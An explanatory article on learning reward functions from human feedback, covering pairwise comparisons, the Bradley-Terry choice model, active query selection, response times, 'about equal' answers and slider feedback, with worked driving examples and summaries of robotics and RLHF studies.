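# Human feedback beyond pairwise comparisons in reward learning: ties, ratings, rankings, feature queries, corrections and language

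## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want a system to do from what they show or tell it. It produces a reward function, which scores each possible behavior by how well it fits what the person wants. A robot can then search for the behavior with the highest score. Engineers can write reward functions by hand, but Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) note in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that people usually struggle to specify every desirable behavior directly. For example, most passengers can recognize a comfortable taxi ride, but few could say how many meters of following distance are worth one extra kilometer per hour.

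In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two behaviors and picks the better one, and software adjusts the reward function to fit the choice. Robotics researchers extended this method, mostly between 2016 and 2021, to let people answer more fully. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) covers choices among many options, full rankings and comparisons on a scale. Other researchers added ratings of single behaviors, questions about reasons, pushes on a robot's arm and ordinary sentences. Most of these methods use the same few pieces of mathematics, which are easiest to see in the example of a self-driving car that has to learn what kind of ride its passenger likes.

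### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one drive or one movement of a robot arm. In driving, the states hold the position, heading and speed of the car and of nearby traffic, and the actions are steering and acceleration. Describing even a few seconds of driving this way takes hundreds of numbers, so researchers summarize a trajectory by its features, which are measurable properties that the reward function weighs. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) used seven features for driving: closeness to the center of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, a preference for the right lane and a penalty for reversing.

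Write ξ for a trajectory and Φ(ξ) for the list of its feature values. The reward is then a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ) = ω₁Φ₁(ξ) + ω₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The engineer supplies Φ. The weights ω belong to the passenger, and nobody knows them at the start.

Suppose the car has only two features, speed and the gap to other cars, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In drive A the car overtakes (speed 0.9, gap 0.3). In drive B it stays behind (speed 0.4, gap 0.8). An assertive passenger, who puts a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on the gap, values A at 0.78 and B at 0.48. A defensive passenger, with those weights swapped, values A at 0.42 and B at 0.72.

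The linear form limits what the reward can express. A weight on speed alone can only express a preference for going faster or slower. To express a preferred speed, the engineer has to build it into a feature, as Sadigh (2017) did in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* with the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit. The reward also can't capture anything the passenger cares about that no feature measures. Bıyık and colleagues later replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown function, and kept the pairwise comparisons.

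### Why comparisons instead of demonstrations

The older way to learn ω is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person demonstrates the task and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstration. This works if the person can demonstrate the task well, which is often not possible with a robot arm because they have to coordinate many joints at once, frequently by remote control.

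Most adults can drive, but they may not want an autonomous car to drive the way they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulated route. At a later session, the students rode as passengers in cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own, which the researchers had disguised. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the participant's own. On each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they *believed* was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67% misidentified which style that was.

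The study is small, the simulator gave no sensation of motion, and the preference for caution reached significance on two of the four tasks. On one lane-change task, the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. The study suggests that a car trained on these students' demonstrations would have learned a style that many of them didn't want, but it probably doesn't show that people want defensive cars.

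In a comparison, the labeler (whoever gives the feedback, whether a robot's user or a paid annotator) only has to recognize the better ride. A query is one question put to the labeler, together with the trajectories it shows. For the car, a query usually shows two drives that begin from the same position in the same traffic. The drawback is that each answer gives little information. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from comparisons very inefficient because it has to recover a continuous function of many dimensions from binary answers, so they combined it with demonstrations.

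### From an answer to a belief

People make mistakes, especially when the options are close, so the learner needs a model of how answers depend on ω. The usual one is the noisily rational model, which assumes that a labeler picks better options with higher probability, in proportion to the exponential of their reward:

P(labeler picks A | ω) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

For two options this is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. As in the Elo ratings of chess players, the difference between two scores predicts how often one side wins. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the labeler picks the better option, from random choice at β = 0 toward perfect reliability as β grows.

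Basu, Singhal and Dragan estimated β from a pilot with a few users and got an average of 1.6 for plain comparisons. At that value, a labeler picks the drive with the higher reward about 83% of the time when the rewards differ by one unit, and about 54% of the time when they differ by 0.1. The estimate doesn't carry over to other studies because β and the size of the weights enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. Researchers therefore fix one of them. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) confines ω to a ball of radius one and uses a formula with no separate β, which amounts to setting β to one.

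The model doesn't account for labelers who misclick or lose attention on easy questions, because its predicted error rate approaches zero as the difference in reward between the options grows. Christiano, Leike and colleagues allowed for such errors in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by assuming a 10% chance that any answer is random.

With the choice model in hand, learning is an application of Bayes' rule. The learner holds a belief, a probability distribution over ω, and multiplies it after each answer by the probability of that answer:

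P(ω | answer) ∝ P(answer | ω) P(ω)

Suppose the passenger from above is equally likely to be assertive or defensive, and β is 5. A defensive passenger would choose drive B with probability 0.82 and an assertive one with probability 0.18, so if the passenger chooses B, the probability that they are defensive rises from 50% to 82%. A second answer that favors "defensive" equally strongly raises it to 95%. If β were 1.6, the first answer would raise it only to 62%, because a lower β means the labeler is less reliable and each answer is weaker evidence.

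In practice, ω can take a continuum of values, and the learner's belief over them soon has no convenient formula. Bıyık and Sadigh approximate the belief with 1,000 weight vectors sampled from it.

The update also has a geometric interpretation. If the labeler always chooses correctly, choosing B means that ω·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) is negative. In the example, the difference in features is (0.5, −0.5), so we learn only that this passenger gives speed less weight than the gap. On a chart with the speed weight on the horizontal axis and the gap weight on the vertical axis, this rules out all weights below the diagonal. With seven features, the diagonal becomes a flat six-dimensional surface, and each answer still rules out the weights on one side of it.

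The surface passes through the origin because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every preference unchanged. The first answer therefore cuts the ball of possible weights exactly in half. Each later answer cuts the wedge that remains, and how evenly it does so depends on the query. With two features and ideal queries, ten answers narrow the direction of ω to about a third of a degree. A query that nearly repeats an earlier one rules out almost nothing new. If the labeler is noisy, each answer makes the weights on the wrong side less probable without ruling them out, so later answers can outweigh a mistaken one.

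### Choosing the next query

Some queries narrow the belief much more than others, so active query selection chooses each query in light of the answers so far. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that most later robotics work builds on. For a candidate pair of drives, the algorithm computes how much of the belief's volume it can expect to remove if the labeler picks A, and how much if the labeler picks B. It looks for the pair that makes the smaller of these two amounts as large as possible, so that the query is useful whichever drive the labeler picks. The algorithm creates new drives that obey the car's dynamics by optimizing the steering and acceleration directly, rather than choosing from a library of recorded drives.

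Sadigh's dissertation tests the method on five driving features, using a simulated labeler whose true weights the experimenter knows. The method learned those weights faster than either a version that generated queries without optimizing them or one that searched a fixed set of queries. Its advantage over the fixed set disappeared when the algorithms could pick differences in features directly, without producing drives that had those differences.

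In the test with people, each participant answered ten queries, which adjusted a belief that started from reference weights, and then rated the resulting drives. Participants preferred the drive from the learned weights to drives from altered weights. But the learned weights were very similar for most participants, so the study didn't show that the car had learned individual taste. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the limits of the features and the simulator.

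The labeler also has to wait while a good query is computed. Bıyık and Sadigh generated queries ten at a time, which shortens the wait but requires more questions overall. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) chose queries by information gain instead of volume removed. Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function, measured in bits.

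### Neural reward models

While roboticists refined linear rewards, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind learned rewards from pairwise comparisons without hand-built features. They showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked them to choose one or call the two equal. They trained a neural network to score each moment of behavior so that the clips' summed scores, put through the Bradley-Terry formula, predicted the contractor's choice. A network trained on human feedback to score outputs is called a reward model. At the same time, a second network learned by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model. Training a system against a reward model fitted to people's judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Each answer took three to five seconds, and with about 700 answers the method nearly matched training on the true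 reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, with 5,500 answers for each game. With 900 queries, in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behavior for which nobody had written a reward function. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations and beat an imitation-only baseline in seven of nine games. OpenAI's InstructGPT and other language models were later trained with RLHF, using written responses in place of clips.

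### What the choice leaves out

When the passenger chooses drive B, the learner records the same answer whether drive A felt slightly brisk or frightening. It could infer the strength of the preference from how often labelers agree, since they split almost evenly on pairs with similar rewards and rarely err on pairs with very different ones, but that requires many similar queries and a reliable value of β.

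We also can't tell from the choice whether B was any good. A passenger who would happily ride in either car can give the same answers as one who would rather get out of both. Adding the same number to every reward leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so Christiano and colleagues had to fix the average of their learned rewards by convention.

Drive B was slower than A and kept a larger gap. The passenger knows which difference mattered, but the learner needs either further queries that separate the two or a direct question, as Basu, Singhal and Dragan proposed. The passenger may also have wanted a third drive, with B's gap and a little more speed. Basu, Yang and colleagues concede this about their own study, which identified the best of the few styles offered rather than the style people actually wanted.

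All of this assumes that the answers come from one passenger. If half the passengers are assertive and half defensive, their pooled answers to this query split evenly, and the choice model can't distinguish them from the answers of one person who can't decide. Under the best-fitting weights, speed and distance then count equally, a style neither group asked for. Christiano and colleagues suspected that inconsistency between contractors labeling the same run was one reason why human answers were sometimes less effective for training than simulated ones.

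## What an answer tells and what it costs

Richer feedback is worth having only if the learner learns more from it than from plain comparisons in the same time. To check this, we need to measure how much an answer reveals about the reward function and the labeler burden, which is the time, effort and difficulty of answering a query. We also need a way to treat a slider position, a push on a robot's arm and a spoken instruction as evidence about the same weights ω.

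### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice that a person makes from a set of options, sometimes without noticing. The choice set C holds everything the person could have done. The grounding ψ maps each option to the trajectory it stands for, because a reward function can only score trajectories. The likelihood then extends the noisily rational model from two drives to the whole set:

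P(person chooses c | ω) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. When an option, such as a sentence, fits many trajectories, their average reward replaces R(ψ(c)).

In a pairwise comparison, C contains the two drives on the screen, each drive stands for itself, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. In a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have driven. Nobody can list them all, but the person still chose one over the rest.

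Switching a robot off is a less obvious case of comparing two trajectories. Suppose a household robot with dirty wheels is about to cross a white rug on its way to the kitchen, and its owner switches it off at the edge of the rug. If the owner had done nothing, the robot would have crossed the rug and gone into the kitchen. By pressing the button, the owner chose instead a trajectory that follows the same path to the edge of the rug, where the robot then stands still.

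In one example, a robot earns reward for reaching the kitchen, loses reward for dirtying the rug, and gets nothing for standing still. A careful owner, who gives the rug a weight of 3 and the kitchen a weight of 1, values the full trip at −2 and, with β = 1, presses the button with probability 0.88. An owner with those weights swapped presses it with probability 0.12. If the robot considers both kinds of owner equally likely, a press raises the probability of the careful owner from 50% to 88%. If the owner doesn't press the button, that probability falls to 12%, so the robot learns in either case.

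This only works if the engineer correctly identifies the choice set. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set is risky because nobody observes it. For example, an owner in another room didn't choose to stay silent, and one who wanted quiet for a phone call wasn't judging the route. An owner who could also have pushed the robot around the rug had a third option, and not taking it is further evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a meta-choice. They apply the same method to the state of a room before the robot arrives. For example, an untrodden carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet.

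Their justification for the exponential form assumes a person who settles for good enough, earning on average ε less reward than the best option would give. Of the many probability distributions over the options that fit this condition, the exponential one assumes nothing else about the person, and its β depends on ε. If two options are one unit of reward apart and the person loses 0.17 units on average, β is 1.6. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. The derivation covers one choice set at a time, so it gives no reason to expect the same β for a comparison, a push and a press of the off switch. Jeon and colleagues' formula for combining several kinds of feedback allows each kind its own β.

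### How much an answer tells

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The information gain of a query is the entropy of the answer minus its expected entropy given the true reward:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | ω)]

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the labeler's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew ω, averaged over its current belief about ω, and it comes only from the labeler's noise. The difference equals the expected fall in uncertainty about ω, but it is easier to compute in this form because a query has few possible answers and ω has infinitely many possible values.

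An answer with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits. It carries that much only if the learner considers all N equally likely beforehand and the labeler never makes a mistake.

| Answer to one query | Possible answers | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two trajectories is better | 2 | 1.00 |
| Which of two is better, or "about equal" | 3 | 1.58 |
| One of four ordered labels, from bad to good, for a single trajectory | 4 | 2.00 |
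| Which of two is better, and which of seven features decided it | 14 | 3.81 |
| A slider with 21 positions between two trajectories | 21 | 4.39 |
| A full ranking of four trajectories | 24 | 4.58 |

Pushes and sentences have no useful ceiling of this kind, since people can push or phrase things in countless ways.

Real answers give far less information than these maximums. Suppose the learner has two equally likely hypotheses: drive A beats drive B by Δ in reward, or B beats A by the same amount. The answer has an entropy of one bit. With β = 1 and Δ = 2, the labeler picks the better drive 88% of the time, noise accounts for 0.53 bits, and the comparison yields about 0.47 bits. With Δ = 0.5, the labeler picks the better drive 62% of the time and the comparison yields 0.04 bits. For small gaps, halving the gap cuts the information to about a quarter.

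The passenger's choice between overtaking and staying behind, which moved the belief from 50% to 82%, provided 0.31 bits of information at β = 5. At β = 1.6, the same question provides 0.04 bits.

Noise also reduces the information in richer answers. If a labeler's slider is equally likely to land on any of the five positions within two steps of the intended one, the noise has an entropy of 2.32 bits. That leaves at most about 2.07 of the slider's 4.39 bits, and fewer if most of the drives deserve similar positions. The ceilings show the most information each format can carry, but ranking the formats also requires data on how people use them.

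### Easy questions

Volume removal, the query-selection method of Sadigh and colleagues, favors questions where either answer would remove much of the current belief about the reward. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question that shows the same drive twice gets the highest possible score on this measure.

When the drives are identical, the choice model gives each answer a probability of one half, whatever ω is. The update therefore halves the belief everywhere, and volume removal counts the missing half as progress. But rescaling the belief so that its probabilities sum to one restores exactly the belief the learner had before.

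Volume removal scores a pair of drives by 1 − P(A)² − P(B)², where P(A) is the probability that the passenger picks A, averaged over the learner's belief. The score is highest, at ½, when the learner thinks both answers are equally likely. That happens when the learner doesn't know what the passenger wants, but also when the passenger can't tell the drives apart.

Information gain distinguishes these cases. For identical drives, the answer has an entropy of one bit, all of it noise, so the gain is zero. If half of the plausible passengers would certainly choose A and the other half B, the answer again has an entropy of one bit, but none of it is noise, so the gain is one bit. Maximizing information gain therefore favors questions whose answers the learner can't predict but the labeler can easily give, without a separate term for ease.

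Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect optimization, because the search usually stops at a locally good query before it finds the useless one. But these queries can still be very hard to answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that has learned only that its passenger wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. A question that splits this range in half would be whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1.

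*Asking Easy Questions* first compared the two methods in simulation, on four tasks with 100 randomly drawn sets of weights. Information gain learned faster on all four and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, probably because easy questions run out. Once the belief is narrow, the remaining candidates for ω give the same ranking for any two drives that differ a lot, so only comparisons between closely matched drives can separate them.

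The researchers then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 people for a reaching task with a Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, in random order. After each question, they rated how easy it had been to choose on a seven-point scale. Participants rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. They also said they couldn't tell the options apart more often with volume removal, and this difference was significant in the two simulated tasks. After the simulated tasks, participants saw the best trajectory under each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain. The researchers left this comparison out of the Fetch task because computing the trajectories would have taken too long.

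The samples are small, and the researchers had participants first rank the features by importance to make their answers more consistent. Casual users would probably give noisier answers. Still, the ratings and final preferences agree with the simulations, and the failure of volume removal is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on the study.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) stated that choosing the most informative query at each step comes close to the best possible sequence of queries. The 2020 article drops this guarantee because the property behind it holds for a fixed list of queries but not when later queries depend on earlier answers.

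### When to stop

The learner tends to gain less information from each further answer, while the labeler's time costs as much as before. Bıyık and colleagues assign each query a cost, subtract it from the expected information, and stop when the result is negative for even the best available query.

Suppose the passenger answers the overtaking question repeatedly at β = 5 and prefers to stay behind each time. The first answer is expected to provide 0.31 bits of information, the second 0.19 and the third 0.06. If a question is worth asking only when its answer is expected to provide more than 0.1 bits, the car should ask twice and then stop.

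The rule considers only the next question, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is enough. Several answers together never give more information than the sum of what each gives alone, because they partly repeat each other. If no single question is worth its cost now, no list of questions can be worth its total cost. But the proof assumes the list is fixed in advance. When each question depends on earlier answers, one answer can make another question more useful, so the rule could in principle stop too early.

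Someone also has to decide how many bits a minute of the labeler's time is worth. The researchers tuned this value on 100 simulated users so that the rule would stop roughly when the learned weights had stopped changing much, then tested the rule on 100 others. It came close to the best stopping point in all four tasks. The human participants always answered a fixed number of questions, so the study doesn't show whether people would think the robot stopped at the right time.

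### Measuring the burden

Researchers have measured burden by seconds per answer, rated ease, error rate and mental load, and the four measures don't always agree. Time is the easiest to record and converts directly into wages. Rated ease is the labeler's judgment, as on the seven-point scale above. The error rate is the share of answers that contradict what the labeler really prefers. Researchers can count these errors in simulation, but with people they have to estimate them, for example by repeating questions. Mental load is the effort of watching, remembering and weighing the options, usually measured by questionnaire.

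Errors already lower the information gain, so a separate penalty for errors would penalize hard questions twice. Ease and mental load affect the information only indirectly, because a tired labeler gives noisier answers and an annoyed one stops answering. The models here assume a constant β and leave out both effects.

Two robotics papers from 2026 timed annotators as they labeled recordings of robot manipulation, and in both, simpler labels took less time. In *Grana* (2026), 12 annotators labeled 100 trajectories in several ways. Numerical scores took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76% of the results. Marking subtasks and action quality took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 90%. A numerical score can carry more bits, but in this study scoring was slower and less reliable.

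*ARM* (2026) compared assigning one of three labels (+1, 0 or −1) with marking the exact boundaries between subtasks. Its five annotators completed 250 samples in an eight-hour shift with the three labels and 100 with the boundaries. The study did not measure how many bits of information either kind of annotation gave about a person's reward.

### Bits per minute

If the labeler's time is the scarce resource, the natural measure of a query is its information gain divided by the time it takes to answer. Bits per query doesn't account for that time, so it favors long questions. A ranking of four trajectories gives the learner at least as much information as a comparison between two of them, but the labeler might have answered several comparisons in the same time.

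Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, show how much this changes the picture. Their learner tries to find out which words people consider positive and which negative. It can ask for the label of one word, for the most positive or most negative word in a list together with its label, or for a full ranking with a line between the positive and the negative words. The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and timed 83 of them on picking a word and 63 on ranking. They measured learning speed separately, with simulated annotators based on existing human ratings. Multiplying the number of questions by the seconds per question gives the total time to reach 75% accuracy:

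| Question | Questions needed | Seconds each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 |
| Rank four words and divide them | 191 | 17.3 | 55 |

Ranking needs 85% fewer questions than labeling but reduces the time by only about 42%, slightly less than picking does. The algorithm learns more per question when people pick from ten words than when they pick from three, but it learns less per minute. For rankings, the predicted bits per second kept rising up to ten words, the longest list considered. The version of the algorithm that maximizes this rate cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues used different response times in the calculation, the best question became a choice between two words.

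The exact winner probably won't carry over to robots. Each extra word in a list to pick from added 0.63 seconds, but an extra drive adds its whole running time, so a labeler who watches four ten-second drives spends 40 seconds before answering. Long lists of trajectories therefore take a lot of time. Giving more detail about trajectories the labeler has already watched takes comparatively little, which favors sliders and follow-up questions about features.

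*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long language-model responses, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked. Marking added only 9% to the time because most of the work was in reading the responses. By the paper's calculation, marking is also more than nine times faster per training pair, because each disliked passage yields an additional pair. That figure overstates the gain in information, since pairs built from the same two responses overlap.

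*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), by contrast, found that explaining a judgment took much longer than making it. Its 21 evaluators took a little under a minute on average to judge an item, then another 275 to 309 seconds to explain their reasoning aloud. To be worth that time, the spoken reasons would have to provide several times as much information as the judgment. The extra time needed for a richer answer therefore depends heavily on whether people can give it while they are judging or have to go back over the item.

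Bits per minute is also an imperfect measure. The learner computes the bits from its model of the labeler, so a wrong β gives a wrong count. Some bits also don't improve behavior. In an example with a robot arm, Jeon and colleagues used several kinds of feedback to narrow the possible weights until all the remaining candidates produced equivalent movements in both training situations and both test situations. More questions would have narrowed the weights further without improving any of those movements.

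### Learning from the response time

The time a labeler takes to answer is also evidence, because people tend to answer quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) calls response times "essentially free to collect", since the software only has to record a timestamp.

The usual model is drift diffusion, which psychologists developed for quick decisions. Evidence for one option or the other accumulates as a random walk, which drifts toward the better option at a speed equal to the gap in reward. The person answers when the walk reaches one of two boundaries. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a version whose choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley-Terry, so response times can extend the standard choice model without replacing it.

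Response times help most where choices stop being informative. In the version with boundaries at +½ and −½ in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a labeler picks the better option 99.3% of the time at a reward gap of 5 and 99.995% of the time at a gap of 10. Distinguishing these gaps by choices alone would take hundreds of answers, but the average decision takes half as long at the larger gap. Response times add little for close options, because going from no gap to a gap of 0.5 shortens the average decision by only about 2%.

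In the drift-diffusion model, the average choice (coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average decision time is proportional to the difference in reward between the two options. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds its estimator on this ratio and allows the ratio to be a more general function of the two options. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* considers models that adapt to a new person from a few examples in their input, without further training. It proves that such a model can't adapt correctly to every new reward from binary choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation if people decide as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

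That assumption is the main weakness of this work. A recorded time also includes reading the options, moving the mouse and being distracted. When a comparison takes seven minutes and most of that is reading, the time depends more on the length of the text than on the strength of the preference. The same problem arises with long robot videos.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within groups, such as answers from the same labeler, and uses only their order, to keep a slow labeler's answers from all looking like weak preferences. Within a group, a quicker answer should go with a larger learned gap in reward. On synthetic data, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full dataset while using 61 to 83% of the data. But the response times in that test were simulated, and the language-model experiments used agreement between annotators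 instead. The saving with real labelers could be smaller, particularly on long texts and videos.

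## "About equal" answers and degrees of preference

Researchers have added two kinds of answer to pairwise comparisons without changing what the labeler watches. An "about equal" button lets the labeler decline to pick a winner, and a slider lets the labeler record both which option is better and by how much.

### What a tie can mean

A labeler who names no winner may find the drives equally good. For example, a passenger who gives speed and the gap a weight of 0.5 each values both overtaking and staying behind at 0.6. Or the labeler may miss a small difference in reward, such as between merging at 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour. Each drive may also have merits that the labeler can't weigh against the other's, as when one saves ten minutes and the other is gentler on a carsick child. And some labelers don't want to answer, because the video stalled or they are tired of labeling.

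A learner should treat these cases differently. If the drives are equally good, their rewards are the same, which is precise information about ω. If the labeler sees no difference, the rewards are close but not necessarily equal. A refusal to answer may provide no information about ω. A reward function can't represent merits that the labeler can't compare, because it gives each trajectory one number, and any two numbers can be compared.

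One way to tell equality from incomparability is to make one of the drives noticeably better, for example with gentler braking, and ask again. If the passenger thought the two drives were equal, they should now prefer the improved one. A passenger who still can't choose probably didn't think they were equal. But this takes a second question, and a single "about equal" button records all four meanings as the same answer.

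### A threshold for noticing a difference

The usual model of ties covers both options of equal value and options whose difference is too small to notice. Bıyık and colleagues used it in *Asking Easy Questions*, building on Krishnan's 1977 choice model, which includes a threshold of indifference. In robotics, Holladay, Javdani and colleagues had already let people express uncertainty about a comparison in 2016.

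In this model, the labeler perceives the difference in reward with some random error and names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold δ, the smallest perceivable difference. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))]

P(B) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B))]

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

They always sum to one. At δ = 0 the labeler never answers "about equal", and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. At δ = 1 they give these percentages:

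| How much better A is | Picks A | "About equal" | Picks B | Picks B if there is no tie option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

The "about equal" option makes decisive answers rarer but more reliable. When two drives differ by 2 units, a labeler who has to choose picks the worse one 12% of the time. With the option, only about 6% of the answers that name a winner are wrong. If the drives are known to differ by 2 units and the learner only has to determine which is better, the query yields 0.52 bits with the option and 0.47 without it.

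The tie option adds a new kind of information when the passenger might also be balanced. Suppose the passenger is equally likely to be assertive, balanced or defensive, with β = 5 as in the earlier example and δ = 1 on the resulting scale. In a plain comparison, a balanced passenger picks either drive half the time, so the probability that the passenger is balanced stays at 33% whatever the answer. With the tie option, an answer of "about equal" raises that probability to 43%. If the passenger picks drive B, the probability that they are defensive rises to 64%, compared with 55% in a plain comparison.

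Bıyık and colleagues tested the "about equal" option with simulated labelers on their four tasks, with δ = 1. The option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. The drop in wrong answers follows from the formulas, since any positive δ makes the worse drive less likely to be chosen on a given question. The faster learning is more interesting, because "about equal" answers also replace some decisive ones, and losing those could have slowed learning.

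To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers ran another simulation in which the learner discarded every "about equal" answer. In the driving, tossing and reaching tasks, it learned more slowly than a learner that used those answers, so the ties themselves were useful evidence there. In the fourth task, an abstract linear system, the two learned about equally fast.

The "about equal" option also helps volume removal, the query-selection method that can favor showing the same drive twice. At δ = 1, such a query scores 0.64 out of a possible 0.67, so other queries can score higher. But at δ = 0.69, a labeler who sees two identical drives gives each of the three answers with probability one third, and the useless query gets the top score again.

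A robot doesn't know a new user's threshold, δ. In a further simulation, each labeler had a δ between 0 and 2, and the learner knew only that it wasn't negative. Learning was slower than with a known δ but still faster than with plain comparisons. All of these simulated labelers followed the learner's assumed model, and the human participants in *Asking Easy Questions* had no tie option, so the simulations can't show whether people choose "about equal" because two drives are close or because they are tired.

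### From three answers to a slider

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the buttons with a slider. Its position ψ runs from −1 for a strong preference for drive B to 1 for a strong preference for drive A, with 0 for no preference. Without noise, the labeler sets it to

ψ = [R(A) − R(B)] / (αG)

and stops at the end of the slider if the result lies beyond −1 or 1. Here G is the largest difference in reward that any two available trajectories can have for this person. The saturation parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of G at which the person already considers a preference strong enough for the end of the slider.

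For the assertive passenger, drive A is worth 0.3 more than drive B. If the largest possible difference is 0.6, an assertive passenger with α = 1 moves the slider halfway toward A, while one with the same preferences but α = 0.5 moves it all the way. The learner therefore has to estimate both what a person wants and how they use the slider. In the noiseless formula, α and G appear only as a product, so they add just one unknown.

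An answer between the two ends tells the learner much more than a choice. When the passenger picks A, the learner knows only that the weight on speed is larger than the weight on the gap, which leaves a half-space, everything on one side of the diagonal. If the passenger moves the slider halfway toward A and αG is known to be 0.6, then

0.5ω₁ − 0.5ω₂ = 0.3

and the weight on speed exceeds the weight on the gap by exactly 0.6. This leaves a single line parallel to the diagonal. If the two weights also have to sum to one, only 0.8 and 0.2 remain.

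With more features, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Because αG is actually unknown, it adds a dimension to that space, and one answer determines less than the example suggests. An answer at the end of the slider gives the learner only an inequality, but a tighter one than a choice provides, because the difference in reward must be at least αG rather than just positive.

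Every set of weights that fits the slider answers also fits the corresponding choices. Wilde and colleagues use this to prove that, for the same questions, the worst estimate that fits the slider answers is never further from the truth than the worst estimate that fits the choices. The proof requires labelers without noise, because a slight error in a slider position would put the true weights off the hyperplane, and the learner would rule them out.

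The practical version therefore adds random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and rounds the result to the nearest step on the slider. Steps of 0.1 give 21 positions. Steps of 1 leave only −1, 0 and 1, which is a comparison with an "about equal" option. Here a labeler tends to answer "about equal" when the difference is less than half of αG. Unlike the threshold in the model with δ, this one depends on how much the available trajectories differ.

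### How much the slider helps in simulation

The main simulation used a harder version of the driving task, with ten features. Wilde and colleagues drew 71 random sets of weights and combined each with four values of α, giving 284 simulated labelers per method. They measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true weights, which is 1 if the directions match. After 20 queries chosen by information gain, alignment was 0.77 with three answers and 0.86 with the slider, which correspond to angles of about 40 and 31 degrees. The slider also gave higher alignment when the learner picked queries at random (0.75 against 0.64) or by maximum regret (0.76 against 0.67), which pairs trajectories that would each be best for one plausible labeler and poor for another.

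The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for information gain after 20 queries, 0.79 for three-way answers and 0.90 for the slider. The slider had already reached 0.81 after ten. By these figures, the learner gained slightly more from ten slider answers than from 20 three-way answers, so the slider would save time if each answer took less than twice as long as a three-way answer. The study doesn't report response times.

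The benefit to the car's behavior was much smaller. Even with three answers, the best drive under the learned weights achieved 97% of the highest possible reward, and the slider raised this to 100%. The slider's lead in alignment also shrank in the original driving task, which has only four features and is easier to learn.

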